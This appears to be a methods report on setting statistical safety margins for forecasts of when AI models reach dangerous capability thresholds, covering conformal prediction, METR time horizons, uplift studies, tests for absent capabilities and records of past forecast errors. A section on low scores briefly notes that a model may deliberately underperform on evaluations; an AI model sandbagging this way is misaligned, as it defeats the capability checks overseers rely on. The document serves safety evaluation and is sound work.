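# Setting safety margins on forecasts of dangerous AI capabilities with conformal and quantile methods

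## What a safety margin on a capability forecast is

A safety margin on a capability forecast is an allowance for the forecast being wrong. A forecaster predicts how well the best AI models will perform on a test by a given date, and a developer or regulator adds the margin to that prediction, or subtracts it from a predicted date, before acting. The margin matters because a model may reach a hazardous level of ability sooner than anyone forecast, and the safeguards for that level take time to build. Developers have mostly set margins by judgement, as a round multiple of computing power or a number of months. They could instead compute the margin from the errors of past forecasts, using statistical methods that don't assume the errors follow a particular distribution.

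### Why developers forecast a crossing

Many AI developers now publish safety policies built on what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls if-then commitments, under which the developer takes a specified precaution if a model reaches a predefined level of ability, called a capability threshold. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training, such as science undergraduates, make and deploy chemical or biological weapons. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model that reaches a "High" threshold needs safeguards before deployment, and one that reaches "Critical" needs them during development.

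Developers could have chosen a trigger other than a capability threshold. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) compares capability thresholds with two alternatives, training compute and direct estimates of risk. Training compute is easy to measure and to predict early on, but it is a very imperfect proxy for risk. A direct estimate of risk would be the ideal trigger, but such estimates are still highly unreliable. The paper therefore recommends that companies rely mainly on capability thresholds for now. However, a developer can plan a training run's compute in advance but learns what the model can do only by testing it, so anyone who wants earlier notice has to forecast the model's capabilities.

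Testing leaves developers little time to prepare safeguards. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, an industry report from the Frontier Model Forum, puts automated comparisons with earlier models at a matter of days, and closer study of a model near a threshold at a few days to a couple of weeks. In an October 2024 entry in its policy's public history, Anthropic (2026) listed its planned protections for the next threshold. They included four layers of defence against misuse and seventeen kinds of security measure, from multi-party approval for access to a model's weights to physical sweeps for surveillance devices. Some of these were already in place, but the rest required engineering work that would take longer than two weeks.

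OpenAI's experience in August 2026 shows how short the notice can be. On 7 August, the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that a few days of tests on Astra, a model still in development, had led it to conclude that it could not rule out the Critical level of cyber capability. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. Eleven days later, according to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), a significant number of Astra workloads were still on hold. OpenAI had also stopped one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and postponed its largest planned run of that kind. The company also cited a security incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face as a reason for slowing down. By 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, it had concluded that the model did meet the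 Critical threshold. No published OpenAI forecast of when this would happen is known, so the episode is evidence of short notice, not of a failed prediction.

Forecasts are meant to give a developer advance notice that its models may reach a dangerous capability. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* is a template policy from an organisation that evaluates AI models. Under the template, a named team periodically sends the chief executive forecasts of when the developer's models may reach its thresholds, "in order to prepare the organization". The developer also halts frontier development if it cannot confirm adequate security within four weeks of starting its full evaluation.

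A single best guess is a poor basis for deciding when to start this kind of preparation. Suppose a developer needs six months to build a set of safeguards and expects a model to cross the threshold in twelve. If that forecast is a median, meaning the crossing is equally likely to fall before or after it, a developer who waits six months to start will be late half the time. This is true even if the forecaster is honest and skilled, and the safeguards will be late more often if forecasts tend to be too reassuring. Being late is also worse than being early. Early safeguards cost money and may delay products, while late ones mean either a hazardous model without protection or a sudden halt. A developer might reasonably accept being late one time in ten or twenty, but few would accept one time in two.

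### The terms, in one example

In an invented example, a developer sets its capability threshold at 70 on a test scored from 0 to 100. The *frontier level*, which is the best score any model in the forecast group has reached so far, is 50 in January. It can never fall, because a weaker new model does not lower the best score already reached. The forecaster's best guess for December is 60.

In December, the frontier level turns out to be 66. The *forecast error* is the observed level minus the forecast level, here 66 − 60 = +6, so a positive error means that the forecaster underestimated capability. This report calls a forecast *optimistic* if it makes the risk look smaller than it is, by putting capability too low or the crossing too late. The term describes the forecast's view of risk, not enthusiasm for AI, so an enthusiast who had predicted 75 would have made a pessimistic forecast, with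 an error of −9.

In January, nobody knows about the +6 yet. But the developer may have a *calibration record*, a set of errors from earlier forecasts of the same kind. Suppose 90% of those errors were below 12. Then 12 is the record's 90% *quantile*, the value below which 90% of the errors fall. Adding 12 points to the forecast of 60 as a *margin* gives an *upper bound* of 72. That is above the threshold of 70, so the developer starts on the safeguards in January, even though the forecast itself is below the threshold.

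If the next error behaves like the earlier ones, the December level has about a 90% chance of staying within the bound. This probability is the *coverage*. The *miss rate* (α) is the accepted probability that capability exceeds the bound, here 10%. A lower miss rate requires a larger margin, which leads to more early starts. In the example, the frontier level ended the year at 66, below the threshold, and the safeguards were ready before anyone needed them. This is common when acting on a margin and isn't evidence that the margin was wrong.

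### Exchangeability and the idea of conformal prediction

The most important phrase is "behaves like the earlier ones", which means precisely that the values are *exchangeable*. Suppose a commuter notes how many minutes late the bus was on each of nineteen mornings. In an illustration from *A Tutorial on Conformal Prediction* (Shafer and Vovk, 2007), one person writes each value on a tile, shakes the tiles in a bag and hands the bag to a friend, who can see all the values but not the order in which they came. The values are exchangeable if every order is equally likely, given what is in the bag.

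Tomorrow's delay adds a twentieth tile. If the delays are exchangeable, it is equally likely to hold any rank among the twenty, so it has a one in twenty chance of being the longest. The longest delay so far is therefore an upper bound on tomorrow's with 95% probability, and the second-longest is one with 90% probability. Ties can only raise these probabilities. The commuter doesn't need a theory of traffic or a formula for how delays spread around their average.

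Exchangeability is a weaker condition than independence. Cards dealt from a shuffled pack are exchangeable because every order is equally likely, but they are not independent, because once the ace of spades has been dealt, no later card can be the ace of spades. Exchangeability can still fail. If roadworks begin in the third week and the delays grow, the latest delay is more likely than the others to be the longest, and ignoring the order of the delays discards information the commuter needs.

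*Conformal prediction* applies this reasoning to the errors of a prediction method. Nineteen past forecast errors now take the place of the bus delays in the bag. If the next error is equally likely to hold any rank among the twenty, it will exceed the largest past error at most one time in twenty, so adding that largest error to the new forecast gives an upper bound with at least 95% coverage. A developer who accepts a higher miss rate can add a smaller past error instead. The forecast can come from a straight line, a complicated statistical model or a panel of experts, as long as the past errors and the next one are exchangeable. *Exchangeability, Conformal Prediction, and Rank Tests* (Kuchibhotla, 2020) identifies exchangeability as central to the method's validity and also links it to rank tests, which compare groups of data by the order of their values.

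### What "distribution-free" removes and what it leaves

Statisticians call the method distribution-free. As Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024) explain in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, the errors need not follow a bell curve or any other named shape, and the forecasting model need not be correct, or even good. The guarantee is also "finite-sample", which means it holds for a small record as well as a large one. This suits capability forecasting, where past errors are few and nobody knows how often very large ones occur.

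Distribution-free methods still assume that the data are exchangeable. A developer who takes "distribution-free" to mean "assumption-free" will trust the margin in the conditions where it is weakest. The guarantee also doesn't ensure that the margin is a useful size. Angelopoulos and colleagues point out that a model that fits the data poorly leads to a large, potentially infinite, prediction set. A developer with a bad forecasting method gets a valid margin, but it may be too wide to act on.

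The 95% describes how often the procedure is right over repeated use, not the reliability of any one bound it produces. Shafer and Vovk explain this in terms of betting. Before seeing any of the data, one could safely offer odds of 19 to 1 that the method's bound will hold, but after seeing the data, one may want to withdraw the offer. For instance, in problems with only two possible answers, the method sometimes returns an empty set of predictions, which is certainly wrong, even though the method is right 95% of the time overall. Similarly, a developer who knows that its next model relies on an untried training technique has a particular reason not to bet on its margin at 19 to 1, even though the margin came from a sound procedure.

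### Three kinds of uncertainty

A forecast can go wrong because the forecaster has misjudged the trend, because the next observation deviates from the trend, or because the trend stops. A data set that Shafer and Vovk use helps distinguish these three errors. In 1900, students of the mathematician Emanuel Czuber drew balls with replacement from an urn holding six numbered balls and counted how often ball 1 came up in every 100 draws. Their first nineteen counts ranged from 10 to 22 and averaged 16.53. The task is to predict the twentieth.

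**The fitted trend.** Here the "trend" is a constant level, with a true value of 100/6, or about 16.67. The students' average missed this slightly because it came from only nineteen counts. The typical error of such an average, calculated from the spread of the counts, is about 0.8.

Even someone who knew the true level exactly could not predict the next count with certainty, because single counts vary around that level by about 3.3. A 95% range for the level alone runs from about 14.9 to 18.1, and ten of the nineteen counts lie outside it. R. A. Fisher's 1935 rule allows for both uncertainty about the level and variation in single counts. It assumes a bell curve and gives a range of 10 to 23. The ranking argument doesn't assume a bell curve and gives an upper bound of 22, the largest of the nineteen counts; the twentieth count was 16.

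**Whether the trend continues.** Both calculations assume that the urn stays the same. If someone swaps the balls before the next hundred draws, you can't detect the change from the nineteen counts.

With AI capabilities, the trend is usually a line fitted to past scores. Its slope is uncertain, the next record score will land above or below it, and the line may bend. A shaded band that covers only the uncertainty in the fitted line is too narrow to serve as a margin, for the same reason that the range 14.9 to 18.1 was too narrow for Czuber's counts. Past forecast errors give a better margin because each is the difference between an actual score and an imperfectly fitted forecast. They therefore already combine the first two uncertainties, and the forecaster does not have to separate them.

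A margin computed from the record accounts for breaks in the trend only to the extent that similar breaks happened, and about as often, during the period the record covers. Developers have written the possibility of a break into policy. Anthropic, for example, counts its threshold for automated AI research as met if, among other conditions, it sees or expects AI capabilities to advance as far in one year as they otherwise would have in two. A margin computed from the slower years would not be guaranteed to cover the faster ones.

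### What developers do at present

Developers already accept that they need some margin, but they have lacked a way to calculate one. Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework, since replaced, had an "alert threshold" to flag that a model might reach a critical level before the next round of tests. The company could adjust the threshold if progress outran the "safety buffer". In the October 2024 entry, Anthropic admitted that its tests in one domain had not been designed to establish the sixfold buffer its earlier policy called for, because its techniques "aren't capable of giving confident buffer predictions". It thought the risk was minimal at the time but added that quantitative predictions might become necessary.

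A search found no developer framework that sets its buffer with conformal methods, but it did not cover every framework in full, so one may exist. Conformal methods have a proven coverage guarantee, but using it to decide when safeguards must be ready is largely a proposal, parts of which have been tested in a few recent trials.

To compute a safety margin, a developer has to put a number on one part of its risk tolerance, the miss rate. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve developers' frameworks against practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They argue that thresholds should include safety margins because dangerous capabilities could arise unexpectedly. They also found that every developer scored below 25% on defining how much risk it will tolerate, often using words such as "severe" or "acceptable"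 with no measurable condition.

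## Choosing the measure and the threshold to forecast

A margin calculated from past forecast errors covers only errors in the quantity being forecast. The developer in the earlier example forecast a test score of 60, added 12 points and compared the result with a threshold of 70. If models become hazardous at a score of 55, the 12 points do not cover that mistake in the threshold, because they came from errors in predicting scores. So before collecting past errors, a developer has to decide what to forecast and what level of it counts as dangerous.

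### What to measure

The main candidates are training compute, a benchmark score, a time horizon and the result of a human uplift study. Compute is easy to forecast but a poor proxy for risk, and a margin on it leaves out the uncertainty about how much ability the compute will produce. Benchmarks cost little to run and are run often, so they provide a long record of forecast errors, but a score of 70 has no meaning outside the test. A time horizon is easier to interpret. It is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%.

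An uplift study comes closest to measuring the hazard itself. Researchers give some people an AI model and others only ordinary tools such as web search, then compare how well each group does. But these studies can take months to plan, run and analyse (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, 2026), so a developer will have few past results to learn from.

The subject of the test matters too. METR found time horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software tasks. Epoch AI, a research group, found that progress had accelerated on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics. It did not find acceleration on another test, WeirdML, but had too little early data to be sure. A developer worried about biological weapons can't assume that its errors in forecasting biology will resemble its errors in forecasting code.

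### Which models, and on what scale

A developer planning its own safeguards needs to forecast how capable its best model will be, while a regulator needs to forecast the best model from any developer. In both cases the frontier level is a better target than the next release's score, because the next release may be a small model. But the frontier level is the highest of many noisy measurements, so one lucky result can set a record that stands until a better model beats it.

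Gaps in testing have the opposite effect. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page of measurements for public models, says it should not be treated as a complete list of the most capable ones. In May 2026 it listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among the recent models without a measurement. If an unmeasured model had the longest time horizon, the observed frontier level is too low, and so is the forecast error.

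Public models also lag behind internal ones, so the hazard may arise inside the company first, as OpenAI's experience with Astra suggests. Outsiders seldom see enough to forecast hazards inside the company. METR disclosed in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. A regulator with only public scores should set its threshold for public models and allow separately for the lag.

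The scale determines which past errors count as large. Suppose a forecaster predicted a time horizon of 1 hour and the outcome was 2, then predicted 8 hours and the outcome was 10. The second error is larger in hours (2 against 1), but the first is larger as a ratio (2 against 1.25). For a new forecast of 20 hours, adding the larger error in hours gives an upper bound of 22 hours, while multiplying by the larger ratio gives 40. Time horizons have grown by repeated doubling, so ratios, or equivalently differences in logarithms, are the natural choice. Errors in hours would grow with the horizon even if the forecaster's skill stayed the same.

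Using logarithms doesn't completely solve the problem. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI models and estimated how hard each task was for the models. Difficulty rose roughly in line with the logarithm of human time, except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it was nearly flat. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. An error of one doubling from the GPT-4 period may not be equivalent to an error of one doubling now. Nguyen and Fithian also see no reason why tasks longer than the present ones should follow the same trend.

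### From a hazard in words to a number

Safety policies mostly define hazards in words. For example, Anthropic's threshold for chemical and biological weapons depends on whether a model can "significantly help" people with basic technical training. Nobody can test that directly without helping someone build a weapon, so evaluators use a safe proxy and need evidence that its results predict how much the model would help with a real weapon.

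Vaccaro and colleagues propose getting that evidence by having experts rate tasks on features such as complexity, the knowledge required and the materials involved. The ratings would give a numerical measure of how similar two tasks are. A proxy would qualify if it predicted results on similar tasks well enough, for example by explaining more than 25% of the variation in data not used to fit the prediction. That threshold is low for setting a margin, because a proxy that explains exactly 25% reduces the typical prediction error by only about 13% compared with guessing the average. The paper's worked example uses assumed values, so the method remains a proposal.

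The measure they recommend is the uplift ratio, U, which is the performance of people with the model divided by the performance of people without it. Because uplift studies are slow, they also suggest a regression that predicts U from public benchmark scores:

U ≈ β₁ × (benchmark 1) + β₂ × (benchmark 2) + …

Each β is a weight estimated from past uplift studies. A developer could then score a new model on the benchmarks, predict its uplift, and run human trials only as spot checks and on models whose predicted uplift exceeds a set threshold.

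This would connect the hazard to something a developer can forecast, but there is not yet enough data to fit the regression. Only five of the nine public evaluations that Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed reported a ratio. Those five give nine values of U across several tasks, ranging from 0.94 to 2.5. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest planning studies around an uplift of 5 as the smallest effect of safety concern, so the regression would have to extrapolate to twice the highest of these values. The values are also unstable. For drafting plans to acquire bioweapons, Anthropic's system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet reported 2.1, and a later card reported 1.5 for the same model. When people score zero without help, U is infinite, and an ordinary regression cannot use that value, even though Vaccaro and colleagues treat it as the most serious warning.

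A developer that forecasts a benchmark score as a stand-in for uplift can be wrong about both the score and how much uplift that score implies. The record of past forecast errors covers only errors in the score. To allow for the other kind of error, the developer can set the threshold at the lowest score at which serious uplift is plausible or, once enough uplift studies exist, track errors in predicted uplift itself.

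### How measurement fails near the top of a test

METR's time horizons are the best-documented case of a good measure running out of room. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced the method. METR times skilled professionals on a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. Where it has no usable times, it estimates them. Each AI model then attempts every task several times, and a program marks each attempt as a pass or a fail. For each model, METR fits a curve:

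p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, and h and β are fitted to the data. When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. β sets how steeply p falls as tasks get longer, and the 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β). If h is 12 hours, the 80% horizon is about 1 hour 11 minutes when β is 0.6 and 3 hours when β is 1.

METR estimated a 50% horizon of just under 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). The ends of that interval are 3.6 doublings apart. METR estimates that the horizon has doubled every 131 days for models since 2023, so the interval spans about 16 months of progress. A forecaster who had predicted 8 or 40 hours could not tell from this result whether the forecast was too low or too high.

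The interval is wide because the suite has few long tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* describes the January 2026 revision, in which 31 of the 228 tasks take a person 8 hours or more. METR had timed people on only five of those. It also reports that no task exceeds 30 hours, so the top of the interval for Opus 4.6 is more than twice the length of the longest task. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

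With so little to fix the top of the curve, results on easy tasks can move the estimate in odd ways. METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, which is better than it really did. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The real model's occasional failures on easy tasks had forced the fit into a shallower curve, and the shallower curve reached 50% further out. Other reasonable choices also matter:

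| Change to the analysis | Effect on the 50% time horizon |
| --- | --- |
| Correcting a mistaken penalty term in the fit (March 2026) | Up to 20% lower for recent models |
| Using other plausible curves | Up to 35% lower for recent models |
| Counting only private tasks | Opus 4.6 falls from 11 h 59 min to 7 h 11 min |
| Capping task lengths at 8 hours | 10–15% lower for recent models |
| Allowing for noise in human times | Perhaps 25–40% lower for Opus 4.6, very uncertain |

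METR notes that most such choices leave the estimates within their wide intervals, and it considers task selection the largest source of uncertainty. The January revision supports this view, since it raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%, cut that of one version of GPT-4 by 57%, and reduced the estimated doubling time for models since 2023 from 165 days to 131.

Uncertainty about how long tasks take humans affects the estimated growth rate of time horizons less than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the results to allow for this uncertainty and for failed human attempts. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A developer who sets a threshold at a horizon of 20 hours can therefore know fairly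 well how fast the horizon is growing and still not know whether it has passed the threshold.

METR has since added longer tasks, in an update published on 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on the new suite, models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. The longer tasks raise the ceiling, but they also make the record of forecast errors inconsistent. If a forecaster made a prediction on the old suite and METR measured the outcome on the new one, the difference mixes forecast error with the change of test. Rescoring earlier models on the new version fixes this, but it isn't always possible. In January METR rescored only 14 of 33 models,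 partly because some of the others were no longer available. If a model's level is above the test's ceiling, the record should show only that, not an invented exact value.

### Benchmark tasks and real work

Even a test with plenty of hard tasks may not reflect what models do in practice. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark-based time horizons with figures that OpenAI (*Research acceleration*, 2026) and Google have published on AI use inside the companies. Naam derived the benchmark-based horizons by converting scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number, into METR-style horizons. At 80% success, these were 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's for the same models. For the whole frontier on 1 September 2026, Naam's reconstruction gave a benchmark-based horizon of 26.7 hours, which was 133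 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. That implies internal horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes.

The size of the gap depends on the success rate. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own, so their 50% horizon is probably near that range. The working week reported for GPT-6 Astra would then be roughly 10 to 20 times longer. That gap is still large, which suggests that it is real and not a quirk of the 80% level.

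Naam responds to three objections. The first is that the Epoch index may be the wrong measure to convert. The second is that Anthropic, which has published less detailed data, may be far ahead of the two companies in the comparison. The third is that some of the internal tasks may be impossible. If more than a fifth of the tasks at every length were impossible because of a missing file or a bad specification, no model could reach 80% at any length, and every model's 80% horizon would be zero. METR similarly notes that if 2% of its own tasks were broken, every model's 99% horizon would be zero.

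Differences in the type of work probably explain part of the gap. METR's original tasks are self-contained and have answers a program can check, but much real work has neither feature. OpenAI's agents passed 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on inference software, which runs finished models. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's November update included tasks that call for judgement, and that AI models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful.

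A benchmark horizon is a cautious measure for a developer whose threshold concerns real research work, because it puts the crossing too early. Dividing the horizon by 33 would not fix this, since Naam finds that the gap widened between June and October. The internal success rate would be a better target, but the published record of it covers only months.

### Low scores and missing abilities

Benchmarks can also understate what a model can do because of under-elicitation, where evaluators get less out of the model than someone else could. Vaccaro and colleagues list things that can raise performance after testing, including better tools, further training on a specialised task and more computing power while the model works. They also warn that a model may deliberately underperform.

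METR tries to limit the problem by testing different scaffolds, the software that gives a model tools and manages its steps, on a small set of practice tasks before the main test. The choice of software can affect a model's score. When METR moved to new testing software in January, it ran both systems on the same tasks, and GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly higher on the old one. GPT-4o's horizon was 9.2 minutes on the old system and 6.0 minutes on the new one.

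If evaluators underelicit every model by the same amount, the forecast errors will look normal and the margin will be correct for the score, but the model will reach the hazardous level before the score reaches the threshold. If elicitation suddenly improves, the score jumps and the next error is larger than any in the record. To avoid both problems, a developer should elicit each model as strongly as a capable attacker could and use the same method for every model in the record.

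Developers also conclude from low scores that a dangerous ability is absent, but supporting that conclusion takes more trials than many evaluations run. *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, a paper by Bukkapatnam and Karuturi at the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, sets out a statistical test for the claim. Let p be the model's true success rate on a dangerous task and p₀ the safety threshold that p must stay below. The one-sided test assumes that the model is dangerous, with p at or above p₀, and rejects that assumption only if such a model would be very unlikely to produce so few successes.

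The simplest case is a model that never succeeds. If its true rate were p₀, the chance of no successes in n independent trials would be (1 − p₀)ⁿ. To keep the risk of a false all-clear at 5%, n must be large enough to bring this to 0.05 or less. Suppose a developer wants to show that a model succeeds less than 1% of the time. After 100 failures in a row, 0.99¹⁰⁰ is 0.37, so a model with a 1% success rate would look this harmless more than a third of the time. The developer needs 299 straight failures to get below 5%. The binomial distribution gives the numbers for other cases:

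| Success rate to rule out | Trials needed with no successes | Trials needed with one success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |

The 5% here is the risk of wrongly declaring an ability absent, which is separate from the miss rate of a forecast margin. A strict test can also require extra trials for a model that rarely succeeds. A model with a true success rate of only 0.1% would succeed at least once in 299 trials about 26% of the time, and the developer would then need more trials to clear it.

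Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also give a sequential version, which checks the evidence as trials come in and can stop early. It needs up to 40% fewer trials on average when the ability is absent. They applied their tests to published data and found that several widely cited evaluations had too few trials to support their claims that an ability was absent.

For developers that test several abilities at once, the paper includes stricter standards, such as the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% among the tests. With five abilities, each gets 1%, and ruling out a 1% success rate takes 459 straight failures. This makes safety harder to claim, because Bukkapatnam and Karuturi start by assuming danger. Vaccaro and colleagues are also right to warn that Bonferroni can hide real risks, since an uplift study usually starts by assuming no effect, and a stricter standard then makes danger harder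 to detect.

The trials also have to be independent, and repeated attempts at one task usually aren't. Nguyen and Fithian found that a model's attempts at the same METR task all had the same result in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected if the attempts were independent. Running 30 tasks ten times each therefore gives much less evidence than running 300 different tasks. More trials can't make up for weak elicitation either, because the test bounds the success rate only for the setup the evaluators used.

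### A checklist for the target

A target can carry a margin if the developer can do the following before computing it:

- Name the hazard, the measure that stands in for it and the evidence that links them, and set the threshold low enough to allow for error in that link.
- Check that the test has enough tasks harder than the threshold, and that the measurement interval there is narrower than the margin is likely to be.
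- State whose models count, whether internal ones are included, and what happens when a leading model goes untested.
- Fix the test version, success rate, scoring and elicitation method, and rescore old models if any of these change.
- Choose a raw or logarithmic scale before looking at which gives the smaller margin.
- Confirm that the measure will produce enough past errors. A 95% bound from the ranking argument needs at least nineteen.
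- For any claim that an ability is absent, report the success rate ruled out, the number of independent trials and the number of successes.

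## Collecting past forecast errors and measuring their bias

Each entry in a calibration record gives the date the forecast was made, the date it was for, the forecast and observed levels, and the error. The margin relies on exchangeability, so past errors have to arise in the same way as the next one will, and most of the rules for keeping a record follow from this requirement.

### Rules for the record

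Every forecast needs an exact date, because a forecaster who has already seen part of the answer has an easier task. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting world events) forecast the longest 80% time horizon that any model would reach by the end of the year. The longest horizon when the survey began was 1.5 hours, and the three groups' median forecasts were between 3 and 3.5 hours. On 8 May, METR published a measurement of 3 hours 6 minutes. Forecasts made before and after that date were based on very different information, so their errors don't belong in the same group.

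The record should also note the latest score the forecaster knew about, which may be out of date. Epoch AI describes an example from a survey of 421 people that the AI Digest ran on AI progress in 2025. The organisers updated the reference scores several weeks after the survey opened. OpenAI's o3 had raised the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, from 55% to 71.7%, but some forecasters still reasoned from 55%.

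All the forecasts should be for the same length of time ahead, because errors usually grow with time. If a forecaster expects two doublings a year and the true rate is three, the forecast will be too low by a quarter of a doubling after three months and by a whole doubling after a year. A developer therefore can't use three-month errors to set the margin for a twelve-month forecast.

Forecasters should also wait until the target date to record the error. Since the frontier level never falls, it can pass a low forecast months early, but no forecast can be confirmed as too high until the target date. A record filled in as results arrive will therefore contain too many underestimates. A result from before the target date gives only a minimum for the error.

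The developer has to choose the scoring rule before the outcome is known. It can be unclear which date to use for a model. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, dates the internal deployment of Claude Mythos Preview to 24 February 2026 and its release to 7 April, and METR measured it a month after the release. A forecast about the end of March would count the model only if the rule used the internal deployment date.

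Scores change after publication too. The survey's median forecast for OSWorld, a test of simple computer use, was 60%. Epoch AI first recorded an outcome of 66.3% and later corrected it to 72.6%, which doubled the error from 6.3 points to 12.6. In the January revision of its suite, METR (2026) added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53. A rule might use either the first published score or the latest one, as long as the same rule applies to every entry.

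A record of forecast errors should include their signs. Suppose a forecaster's last four errors were +2, +3, −1 and −30, where a positive error means the forecast was too low. A developer who ignored the signs might add 30 points to the next forecast, even though none of the four forecasts underestimated capability by more than 3.

Forecasts should stay in the record even if they failed or became hard to score. The AI Digest survey asked whether OpenAI's risk rating for persuasion would rise, but OpenAI dropped that category in April 2025, so the question had no answer. Such an entry should be marked void, with the reason, so that others can check whether the voided forecasts were mostly ones that looked wrong.

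### Forecasts of benchmarks and revenue

A safety margin only has to cover scatter if forecasters underestimate AI progress about as often as they overestimate it, but it has to be larger if they usually underestimate it. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares forecasts by several groups with actual progress over the 18 months up to October. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders mostly expected slightly more progress than happened, and Todd's rule of thumb is that what they promised in six months took six to eighteen.

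Todd's forecasts are useful because they include numbers. In August 2025, Todd expected the best score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems, to reach 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. The best score was 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, Todd forecast 23% for the end of 2026, but the score reached 53% by the end of 2025. The two forecasts for the end of 2026 were too low by at least 62 and 30 points, though both were higher than most of the panel's. Todd did better on the 80% time horizon, with a forecast of 6 hours for the end of 2026 that seemed on track in October. Of five formal forecasts, three were within Todd's stated intervals and two were much too low.

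The largest miss was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median respondent expected AI to solve a major open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, around 2054. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one in September 2026. Todd had put the chance of AI solving such a problem by the end of 2027 at 7%.

In October, Todd scored forecasts for December, so the tally probably leans towards underestimates for the reason given above. The forecast most likely to prove too high, that frontier AI companies would reach $225 billion in annualised revenue by the end of the year, was still open. But scoring early can't explain the FrontierMath error, which was already enormous.

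Todd gives two reasons for forecasting progress that was too slow. In early 2025, nobody could tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so Todd often chose a number halfway between the fast trend and the slow one. Todd also underestimated how quickly scores rise on a steady exponential trend, where going from 10% to 20% takes as long as going from 2% to 4%. By the end of 2025 Todd had corrected both mistakes, and the later forecasts were more accurate. This complicates a calibration record, because the earlier errors came from a method that Todd no longer uses.

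Ajeya Cotra's forecast for 2026 shows why scoring a forecast early can mislead. On 14 January, when the longest 50% time horizon was about 5 hours, Cotra gave a median of 24 hours for the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. The long-run trend pointed to slightly less than 20 hours, but Cotra went higher in case progress had sped up. In February, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. Measured in doublings, that was more than half the way from 5 hours to the median, with ten months left in the year. In March, Cotra called the forecast much too conservative and guessed that the horizon would be over 100 hours by the end of the year.

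The 12-hour estimate did not prove the January forecast wrong, because it was still below the forecast's 20th percentile and was very uncertain. The best later evidence is Faisal's report that in November models could finish tasks of about a working week. If that means 40 hours, the January median was about 0.7 doublings too low, and the outcome is at Cotra's 80th percentile, which a good forecaster should expect outcomes to reach or exceed one time in five. The March guess would then be at least 1.3 doublings too high. METR changed its tasks in between, so neither number is an exact measure of forecast error, but Cotra quite possibly underestimated progress in January and overestimated it in March. A record should keep the two forecasts as separate entries.

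The AI Digest survey gives a more balanced picture than Todd does. It had set questions, a common deadline and hundreds of forecasters, among whom Cotra came third. These were the median forecasts for the end of 2025:

| Benchmark | Median forecast | Outcome | Error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research, human experts = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 | +0.03 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 88% | 80.9% | −7.1 points |
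| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 62% | 82% | +20 points |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 60% | 72.6% | +12.6 points |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% | +0.7 points |

The forecasters were nearly exact on FrontierMath, where Todd and most of the other panel members later made large errors. Unusually, half of the forecasters expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Even so, they forecast $16 billion in combined annualised revenue for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, when the actual figure was $30.4 billion.

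### A forecast that ran ahead of events

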